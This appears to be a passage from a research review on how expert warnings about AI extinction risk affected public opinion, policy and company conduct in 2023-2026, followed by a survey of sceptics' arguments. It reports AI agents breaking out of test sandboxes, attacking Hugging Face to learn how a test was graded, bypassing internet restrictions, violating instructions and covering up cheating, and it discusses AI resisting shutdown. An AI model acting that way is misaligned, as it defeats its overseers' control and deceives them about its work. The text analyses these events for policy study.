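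People can rate two dangers as serious at once, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore accepts the experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question. That seems right, because no headline experiment can show how a parliament would have spent its time if nobody had written the letters.

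### Whether extinction warnings move people to act

People can accept a warning and do nothing about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that this is the usual response to warnings of extinction by AI, and give three reasons:

- People avoid reminders of their own death, and defend themselves by dismissing the message.
- They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly improving AI feels unrealistic.
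- They engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

As evidence, the paper cites Google searches for "AI extinction", which stayed very low after the pause letter and the *Statement on AI Risk*. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. Searches are a crude measure of public opinion, since people can change their minds about AI without searching for either phrase.

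In October 2025 the team also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction did worst. Messages that appealed to consensus did worse than those that described a concrete risk. This comparison is the closest thing to a test of consensus messaging on AI.

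This method ranks messages but does not measure whether any of them works. One theme would come last whether all 18 persuaded people to write to their representative or none did. The test also did not record whether anyone signed or wrote anything. Trippenbach and colleagues also held focus groups, in which people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. These responses undermine the paper's claim that jobs are among the themes most likely to mobilise people. The four authors work in advocacy and campaigning, so they know the practical problem well, but they also have an interest in finding a message that persuades people.

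The ranking is still useful to a campaigner who has to choose one leaflet. It is a poor guide to whether the expert statements failed, because the experts were mostly trying to reach governments, journalists and each other.

### Letters compared with events

Public opinion of AI was already poor before the incidents of summer 2026. In April, Renbarger (2026) reviewed 13 polls in *US Public Opinion Is Shifting Hard Against AI* and found that job losses were by far the biggest fear and that people in both parties wanted more regulation. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27 per cent of US workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. People who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may therefore be thinking of their jobs.

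On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on social media that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030. CBS News reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reports that Coxon's post drew over 170 million views and that CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed him.

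After the resignation, the pollster David Shor reported that the salience of AI, meaning how important people think it is compared with other issues, had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. thezvi reproduces his posts without their dates. If Shor meant the days just after the resignation, salience rose as much in that week as in a year that included two of the largest open letters, the *Statement on Superintelligence* and *Pacing the Frontier*, and the most alarming AI incident so far, the attack on Hugging Face.

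Coxon was not solely responsible for the change in opinion. Hubinger's estimate, Trump's "hoax" posts and an essay by Dario Amodei in favour of slowing AI development all appeared in the same days. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes the essay as a response to the warnings from Anthropic's staff. The attack on Hugging Face had also given people a recent example of AI agents escaping control, and without it the post might have sounded like science fiction.

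Even after this rise, AI ranked 22nd of the 39 issues on Shor's list, roughly level with crime. He found that 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. It is odd that so many people see such a threat as possible yet rank 21 issues above it. Perhaps they think the threat is distant or that voting can't affect it, or perhaps they say "somewhat likely" without much thought.

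Later polls found similar levels of concern:

- From 13 to 15 September, Public First asked 2,064 US adults for Politico how great a risk AI posed of destroying humanity. The Blaze reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, with little difference between the parties. On policy, 48 per cent wanted a pause in AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue.
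- Half of the voters in another poll thought AI was moving too fast, according to Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, published on 16 September.
- An AP-NORC poll put the share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast at 64 per cent, as reported on 8 October in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).
- At the end of October, Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

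Two polls taken three weeks apart found that 50 and then 64 per cent of people think AI is moving too fast, but because they were different polls, the figures don't establish that the share rose. Question wording also affects the results. thezvi reproduces a report of a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured "slowing or stopping" AI development, whereas 48 per cent told Public First they wanted a pause. Presumably many people want AI to slow down but not stop.

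None of these polls shows that AI had become a leading concern for voters. On 29 October, days before the midterm elections, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war came first.

### Why a resignation may persuade where a letter does not

A public resignation over AI risk is probably stronger evidence of fear than a signature on a letter. If 60 per cent of the AI employees who truly fear a catastrophe would sign a letter about it, and 30 per cent of the others would sign because the wording is vague or their colleagues have signed, a signature doubles the odds that the person is afraid. If 2 per cent of the fearful employees would resign publicly over the danger, but only 0.05 per cent of the others, a resignation multiplies the odds by 40. These percentages are invented, but the real ones probably differ in the same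 direction, because few people give up a good job over a fear they do not have.

What Coxon gave up by resigning also weakens a common objection to the letters. Readers can suspect chief executives who sell AI of signing warnings to advertise how powerful their products are. That suspicion makes less sense for someone who has just left the company, though he may still want attention or a new career. The resignation is evidence only that Coxon was sincere, since companies with thousands of employees would probably lose a few to such fears even if the fears were groundless.

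What a person gives up by resigning can't be the whole explanation, because earlier resignations had much less effect. Understanding AI mentions William Saunders, who told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he had lost faith in its decisions, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that "the world is in peril". The article suggests that people were more willing to listen in September, after a summer of news about companies that could not control their agents, and when many Americans were already angry about data centres. Luck probably mattered too, as it does for most posts that spread this widely.

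Coxon's message was also easier to repeat than a letter's. *Pacing the Frontier* made a rather technical request, and its signatories disagreed about what they wanted. Coxon made a single claim, and television programmes could invite him to explain it.

His success counts somewhat against the theory that people shut out reminders of their own death, since "could kill us all" is a very direct reminder. It does not refute the theory, because Trippenbach and colleagues expected bold messages to attract attention before people dismissed them, and views and interviews measure only attention. A fair test would be to ask the same people some months later whether they still worry and whether they have done anything about it.

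The letters may still have helped once people were paying attention. When CBS News explained Coxon's warning, it took its definition of superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute's petition and mentioned that Hinton had signed it. The letters let reporters who had never heard of Coxon see within minutes that famous scientists shared his fear. Polls can't measure this influence because they can't show what people would have thought in September 2026 without the letters.

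## Have the statements changed what governments and companies do?

Political leaders have quoted the expert statements and set up bodies to study the risks, but nobody has shown that a statement changed what a government or company did. The case for influence is strongest for 2023. Governments and companies did more in 2026, but mostly after AI agents had attacked real organisations, and the attacks explain most of what they did better than the statements do.

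### What would count as influence

Timing is the weakest evidence that the statements influenced policy, because experts now issue them so often that almost any policy follows one. Between 28 July and 13 October 2026, the longest gap between two statements was 50 days, so a government that acted that autumn would almost certainly have done so soon after one.

A quotation is better evidence, since it shows that a politician or speechwriter knew the text and thought it would help. But politicians also quote experts to justify what they have already decided. To show that a statement caused a decision, a historian would want minutes or testimony showing that officials changed their plans after reading it, and would have to rule out other reasons for the change. Nobody seems to have published such records for any of the decisions credited to the letters.

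### From the 2023 letters to Bletchley

In April 2023, a month after the pause letter, the British government promised £100 million for a taskforce that would help Britain build advanced AI as well as make it safe. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, and the official note of the meeting lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. Six days later the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, signed by Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

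The statement probably did not give Sunak the idea for the summit, because a government can hardly plan a world summit in eight days and he had already heard the warning in person from three of the signatories. Politicians did find the statement useful afterwards. On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel on AI like the IPCC. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) cites her speech as a sign that the idea of catastrophic AI was already shaping policy.

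Sunak quoted the same sentence on 26 October, in the speech in which he announced the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test advanced models. He added that some experts thought such a catastrophe would never happen, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. Of the events of 2023, this speech comes closest to showing that the statement influenced a government, because Sunak used the experts' warning to argue for a decision he was announcing. But the institute grew out of the taskforce, which his government had funded before the statement was published. The United States announced its own institute a few days later, during the summit.

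Twenty-eight countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because people failed to keep the models aligned with human intent. The declaration does not mention extinction or cite any of the letters. The signatories promised to cooperate on research and policy but placed no limits on developers.

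The governments' most lasting decision was to commission the scientific assessment that became the International AI Safety Report. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as part of an effort to build consensus about the risks. At the summit, the UK's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, acknowledged that there was no consensus on how, when or even whether the risks would materialise, according to the Canadian news outlet The Logic. The governments may therefore have ordered the report as much because experts disagreed as because some of them had signed a letter.

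### Whether ChatGPT would have been enough

The Logic traced both the summit and the wave of worry about human survival to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If that is right, ministers would have met AI executives in 2023 even if nobody had written a letter. The timing gives this some support, since the G7 countries began a joint process on AI at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, before the one-sentence statement came out. No world summit followed the 2015 letter or the Asilomar principles, although leading researchers backed both, so warnings apparently did little before ministers had a product they could try for themselves.

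But using a popular chatbot doesn't by itself make people worry about extinction. Many people who tried ChatGPT in early 2023 worried about schools, jobs or copyright instead. ChatGPT probably made governments pay attention to AI, and well-known researchers then persuaded some of them to consider catastrophic risks. The sentence that von der Leyen and Sunak quoted is evidence of the researchers' influence, but it can't show that the public statement mattered more than private conversations with the same researchers.

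### No pause, and summits about investment

The six-month pause that the pause letter called for did not happen. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

Governments' interest in catastrophic risk did not last either. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the US think tank CSIS, counts 29 signatories to the Bletchley declaration but only 11 at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Companies did make the Frontier Safety Commitments in Seoul, which are voluntary promises on managing the risks of their most capable models. France hosted the third summit in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), published by the Canadian Prime Minister's Office, includes access to AI, innovation, jobs and the environment among the participants' priorities. It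 mentions safety mainly in a list of qualities AI should have, between "ethical" and "secure".

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI, according to the columnist Parmy Olson. She thought the agreement did almost nothing for safety. The Logic noted that Macron advertised France's spare nuclear power to companies that build data centres. The trade partnership eTrade for all interpreted the final statement as the end of the predominant focus on long-term risks. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* was less gloomy, because researchers at the side events had made progress even though political momentum had waned in the main hall.

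The Paris summit took place within weeks of the first full International AI Safety Report and nearly two years after the *Statement on AI Risk*. Governments had far better scientific advice than before Bletchley, but they did less about catastrophic risk.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company no longer intends to pause unless it is well ahead of its competitors. Amodei, its chief executive, had signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He still loosened a rule meant to help prevent extinction, and competition is the obvious explanation.

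### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* as companies but made no promises by doing so. The signatories wanted the US government to act, and rules that bind every company protect each one from rivals that would otherwise carry on. A company could therefore endorse the text because it sincerely feared the technology or only because it feared its competitors.

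Pausing alone is a better test of a company's motives, because the company gives up part of its lead. In August OpenAI stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links this pause to an agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links it to earlier incidents.

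Whichever account is right, a security failure preceded the pauses, which also seem to have been meant for repairs. Each company stopped work on its own systems, mostly for weeks rather than months, and OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in new safeguards. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had instead asked for tools for an international slowdown. Fear of lawsuits and regulators may have contributed, since a company that carried on would have looked reckless. Anthropic paused some of its training about six months after weakening its promise to pause, so the written promise does not seem to have been the deciding factor.

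Expert texts more plausibly influenced Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Six weeks earlier he had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and his essay repeated its main verb, "pace", and its call for international cooperation. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Admitting evaluators hurts a company's business much less than falling behind, so commercial interest explains fairly well why the companies adopted that proposal first.

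Experts among Amodei's own employees may also have influenced him. More than 500 Anthropic employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from the company four days before the essay appeared. Because they can leave, researchers who are hard to replace can pressure a chief executive in a way that professors can't.

### What governments did in September 2026

On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal for international oversight of AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) describes the benefits and risks of AI, then discusses AI systems that had recently got around safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The Hindustan Times article *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that 22 leaders, including Ursula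 von der Leyen, backed the appeal, and that the signatories also referred to warnings from scientists and technology executives.

Støre gave a slightly different reason, saying that he was responding to concerns from representatives of AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). He may have meant executives such as Amodei or employees such as Coxon. Either way, people inside the companies seem to have persuaded him more than academics did. The leaders asked for mandatory testing before release, the sharing of reports on serious incidents, and work towards a UN institution that could convene governments when AI systems cross certain thresholds. The organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), and Stubb said that he and Støre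 were not doom-mongers.

Two days later Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Altman's company had built the agents that carried out the July attack on Delangue's, so the incident is the best explanation for the choice of speakers. Earlier that week the UN's own scientific panel had warned that safeguards were "unravelling", which may have made the Council more willing to listen.

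On 29 September Donald Trump and the chiefs of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The external auditor resembles Amodei's evaluators and a proposal in the paper on an intelligence explosion, but that does not show where the idea came from.

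Trump had called the fear of AI a hoax 15 days earlier, so respect for the experts does not explain his signature well. The midterm elections were five weeks away, polls showed widespread worry about AI, and the summer's incidents were still in the news. The companies could show voters that they were doing something without accepting any legally enforceable duty. Commercial and electoral interests best explain the accord's form, although there might have been no accord without the incidents.

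### The Paris declaration of November 2026

On 9 November Macron brought together governments, companies and researchers, mostly by video, and some of them signed a declaration on AI safety. The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories made three main commitments:

- They will build a common framework for testing the most capable models, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and will publish the results that are not sensitive.
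- Developers will disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and will install ways to shut models down, including during training.
- Governments and companies will share warnings about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The signatories credit five earlier efforts with preparing the ground: the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting on AI at Évian in June 2026, the Security Council briefing, and the call by Stubb and Støre. They don't mention any letter by experts, the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel. The only documented link between the experts and the Paris signatories is therefore indirect. Scientists gave warnings, the 22 leaders referred to them, and the Paris signatories referred to the leaders.

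Yoshua Bengio took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), and his organisation LawZero supported the declaration. He may have influenced the wording, but readers can't tell from the final text which parts, if any, were his.

It isn't clear who signed. The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. The list was still open, so the three governments may have joined later. But the nine governments on the Dutch list are also exactly those whose heads of state or government took part in the meeting, so the Dutch government may have counted participants as signatories. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France*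 (2026) records that the prime minister joined the call but doesn't mention a signature. The Canadian text also omits "verification", which the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include among the urgent priorities.

The two Paris meetings are useful to compare because they had the same host. In February 2025 Macron's guests barely discussed catastrophe, but in November 2026 they wrote about loss of control and shutting models down. Both times, expert warnings were available and France wanted investment. The main changes between the meetings were that AI systems became much more capable and broke into real organisations. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also presents the declaration against this background.

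Macron and Altman had already asked for international rules at Évian in June, SecurityWeek reported, so the July attack can't be the whole explanation. A week before Évian, the US government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, which gave other countries a practical reason to want common rules.

Commercial interest probably shaped the details. The leaders' call in September had demanded mandatory testing, but in Paris, where companies signed too, developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". In return, governments promised them legal certainty. Some governments also have money at stake. Shortly before, Canada had announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, one of the signatories, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

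The legal scholar Florian Martin-Bariteau told Global News that he did not object to the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary promises had failed before. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) also thought the declaration was too weak, and notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA had helped to organise the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which wanted enforceable limits in operation by the end of 2026. Seven weeks before that deadline, the signatories in Paris had agreed to build a framework for measuring the risks but had not said what level of risk would be unacceptable.

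### Whether the warnings moved policy in a harmful direction

Some critics think the extinction warnings have had too much influence. Bareis and colleagues describe these critics' argument that the warnings draw money and regulators' time away from present harms, such as the power of large technology companies, society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure, and police use of AI against vulnerable groups.

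Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. This is a reason to doubt the warnings, but it does not show how they affected policy. On that question, the paper relies mostly on examples, including von der Leyen's speech and SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for the most advanced models. The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the statement, helped to draft the bill, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, so it is an example of a failed attempt to change the law. The paper also cites Musk's alliance with Trump as perhaps the most striking case of such thinking reaching political power, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's view that the danger is a hoax.

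Critics want to blame the statements for bad policy and campaigners want credit for good policy, so both have a stronger case if the statements were influential. Both therefore have a reason to treat a quotation in a speech as proof of influence.

One reply to the critics is that the first Paris summit, in February 2025, partly tested their argument. Governments there gave priority to jobs, the environment and avoiding market concentration, much as the critics wanted. They set up observatories and a platform for AI in the public interest, but the statement they signed imposed no binding rules on companies. Dropping extinction from the agenda did not make governments any firmer about present harms, though one summit can't settle the question.

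Another reply is that many of the measures would help with both kinds of harm. Legal liability and a duty to report incidents both apply when an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, whether or not its successors could ever threaten humanity. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objected to the leaders' call, arguing that societies are losing control of companies rather than of a technology. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he wanted governments to enforce existing law and threaten executives with prison instead of spending years on a global agreement. Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter, also demanded criminal liability for executives in response to the same week's events.

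## On what grounds do experts reject the warnings, and when does dissent become denial?

Experts reject the extinction warnings for different reasons, some of which conflict. Emily Bender thinks talk of extinction advertises AI companies' products, while Yann LeCun thinks it is terrible marketing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to have time to bring AI under control. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety researcher, objects that people discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. The incidents of summer 2026 weakened some of these arguments much more than others.

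### LeCun on the limits of language models

LeCun has left Meta and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. His main argument is that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. These models learn mostly by predicting the next word in a text. He made this argument to an audience in Paris in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). He proposes "world models" instead, which build an internal picture of their surroundings and predict how those surroundings will change. If he is right, the companies that warn about superintelligence are not close to building it.

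In a 2019 article for Scientific American, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that the urge to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence, so an intelligent machine need not have it. LeCun also said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI improves step by step in many fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

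The usual reply to the argument that AI will have no urge to dominate is instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine with almost any goal may resist being switched off, because it couldn't achieve the goal once it was off. OpenAI's agents caused harm on a small scale without such an urge when they broke into Hugging Face to find out how a test was grading them.

LeCun blames the attack on OpenAI's engineers. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed sandboxes (isolated test environments). An article from the University of Sydney similarly describes a gross failure of security in which the models simply optimised for the test. The sandboxes were clearly inadequate, but the agents did not do exactly what OpenAI asked. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom)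 Is Stupid*, an article sceptical of extinction forecasts, notes that the agents violated instructions and covered up cheating. An AI system that attacks a company to do well in a test is also a fair example of what safety researchers worry about.

LeCun's argument about language models is harder to judge. In Seoul he said that current AI only reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. This exception is large because AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software, and the theory of an intelligence explosion requires only AI that can do AI research. LeCun may be right that a human-like grasp of the physical world requires a different design, but a system might be dangerous without that grasp.

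### Narayanan and Kapoor on AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They think it can transform society, but they see it as a tool rather than something like a separate species. They expect AI to spread slowly because people will be careful about using it where mistakes could have serious consequences, which gives institutions time to adapt. They also think people can control AI systems from outside, for example by restricting what they can access, without first solving the alignment problem.

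The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, replied to *AI as Normal Technology* in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes six theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict "speed limits" to AI progress, and that control without alignment is enough. Another critic, oliviahelens, objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* to the inference that the technology is normal because its effects arrive gradually.

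The summer's incidents exposed a gap in the argument that slow adoption limits AI's risks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so it made no difference how cautiously hospitals or banks were adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor largely concede this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They write that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

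They still think that control methods already known in 2026 would have prevented the attack, but they don't regard control as a solved problem. They want more research on it and legal liability for companies whose agents cause harm. They also stand by their "continuity hypothesis" that dangerous behaviour will become visible while AI systems are still too weak to do serious damage. The agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely.

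That is some evidence for the hypothesis, but we can't observe incidents that agents successfully concealed. According to The Nation, outside investigators uncovered many of the summer's hacks. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind the independent report on Hugging Face, warned that future groups of agents could hide their activity better.

Someone can expect gradual progress without thinking the risk is low. The safety researcher Paul Christiano had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he wrote that he saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports.

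### Bender and Gebru on who benefits from the warnings

Bender argued in 2023 that predictions of doom are also hype, because they make the software sound amazing enough to take over the world. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute and has co-written work with Bender, also rejects much of the talk of risk as fantasy. Both want attention on the harm that AI companies do now. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) says she rejects a framing that AI's promoters share with those who fear it. She would rather discuss the industry's economic power and the regulation of data and labour. AlgorithmWatch similarly argues in a position paper that nobody should treat superintelligence as inevitable.

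Even if companies gain from the warnings, the warnings could still be accurate. Drug companies profit when people learn that high blood pressure kills, which is true. The profit motive is a good reason to discount what AI executives say about the power of their products, but not to discount a warning from a professor who owns no shares in AI companies.

The warnings are also unlikely to be good advertising. The Nation cites a Pew poll in which the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026. LeCun likewise calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, has a more plausible version of Bender's argument. He told the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) that doomsday stories help AI labs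 "recruit certain types of folks". He offers no data, but if he is right, a company might gain from these stories even if its customers dislike them.

The events of 2026 weakened the marketing explanation. A company that wanted to advertise its agents' power would presumably not have waited for outsiders to discover what the agents had done. But Bender and Gebru's case about present harms doesn't depend on that explanation, because biased training data and underpaid workers are problems whether executives who talk about extinction are lying, mistaken or right.

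### Khlaaf on numbers without measurements

Khlaaf works at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and used to work on safety at OpenAI. According to Mediafax, she objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment. She also warns that using AI models to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures.

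Nobody has test results that could show which estimate of the extinction risk from AI is better, whereas engineers who assess a reactor can measure how often its parts fail. If a pump fails once in 1,000 attempts, and its backup independently fails just as often, both will fail about once in a million. The argument that AI could cause extinction also has several steps, which *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) lists as an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment. Someone who gives each step an even chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, puts the risk at 12.5 per cent (½ × ½ × ½). Someone who gives each step one chance in ten puts it at 0.1 per cent, which is 125 times lower.

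Khlaaf's premise has held up better in 2026 than any other discussed here. The incidents showed that agents can escape from a poorly secured test. That is relevant to an early part of the argument, but it is little evidence of whether a much more capable system would kill everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the complaint that people who give odds are "just giving you their gut feeling". Even Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger, wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

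The best reply to Khlaaf's objection is that a risk can be large even if nobody can measure it. An engineer who didn't know how often a reactor's pumps failed would not approve the reactor. The objection also applies to people who dismiss the risk. LeCun told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, but he has no more measurements to support that view than Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has to support his estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance within a decade.

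### Five features of denialism

In 2009 the public health researchers Pascal Diethelm and Martin McKee listed five features of denialism, building on earlier work by Mark and Chris Hoofnagle. Diethelm and McKee's examples included denial that HIV causes AIDS and that smoking causes cancer.

- **Conspiracy claims.** Deniers explain agreement among experts by a plot rather than by the evidence.
- **False experts.** They present people without relevant knowledge as authorities, often while attacking the established ones.
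- **Selective evidence.** They cite isolated studies that support them, or attack the weakest studies on the other side as if the whole field depended on them.
- **Impossible standards of proof.** They demand evidence that no research could supply, such as exact temperature records from before the invention of the thermometer.
- **Faulty logic.** They misrepresent their opponents or use false analogies. Defenders of smoking, for instance, have pointed out that Hitler opposed it.

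It is easy to see some of these features where they are absent. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* accuses big AI companies of stressing danger to block open-source competitors. This is an ordinary claim about lobbying that a journalist could check. A claim about motives becomes a conspiracy theory when its supporters treat contrary evidence as part of the plot. Some sceptics on social media did this when they dismissed Coxon's resignation as a publicity stunt, even though he was accusing the companies he had left.

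People who warn about AI can fail the same tests. Sceptics who ask for a past case of human extinction set an impossible standard of proof, and so do people who ask sceptics to prove that no future AI could ever kill everyone. The test of false experts works badly for both camps, since nobody has a record of predicting such an event.

Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at almost 100 per cent, sorted the sceptics' arguments by subject in his 2021 paper *AI Risk Skepticism*. He has six groups:

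| Type of objection | Example |
|---|---|
| Priorities | Other problems matter more, or advanced AI is too far off |
| Technical | Superintelligence is impossible, or people could switch it off |
| Safety research | Nobody can do useful safety work yet |
| Ethical | A superior intelligence would be good, or deserves to replace us |
| Biased | Safety work would slow down research |
| Miscellaneous | Regulation will prevent the problem |

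Yampolskiy's checklist is useful for classifying objections. LeCun's claim about language models, for example, is a technical objection, while Bender's stress on present harms is partly about priorities. But the checklist can't separate dissent from denial, because an honest researcher and a dishonest lobbyist could both say that superintelligence is impossible. Yampolskiy also compares scepticism about AI risk with the rejection of other science and suggests ways to reduce that scepticism, which makes sense only if the sceptics are wrong.

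### When dissent harms inquiry

Scientists usually benefit from dissent, because critics find mistakes. In a 2015 paper on climate scepticism, the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued that dissent from a hypothesis can nevertheless damage research, and gave four conditions that together are enough to show that it does:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
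2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The dissenters avoid risks to producers at the public's expense. For example, they would rather let a harmful product stay on sale than restrict a harmless one.
4. The producers and the public are largely different people.

In their 2018 book *The Fight Against Doubt*, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reject the search for criteria that identify harmful dissent. They argue that nobody has found a reliable way to identify it, and that attempts to suppress it may also silence useful critics. They think people who want better policy should pay more attention to public trust in scientists and to disagreements about values, since two people can accept the same evidence and still want different laws.

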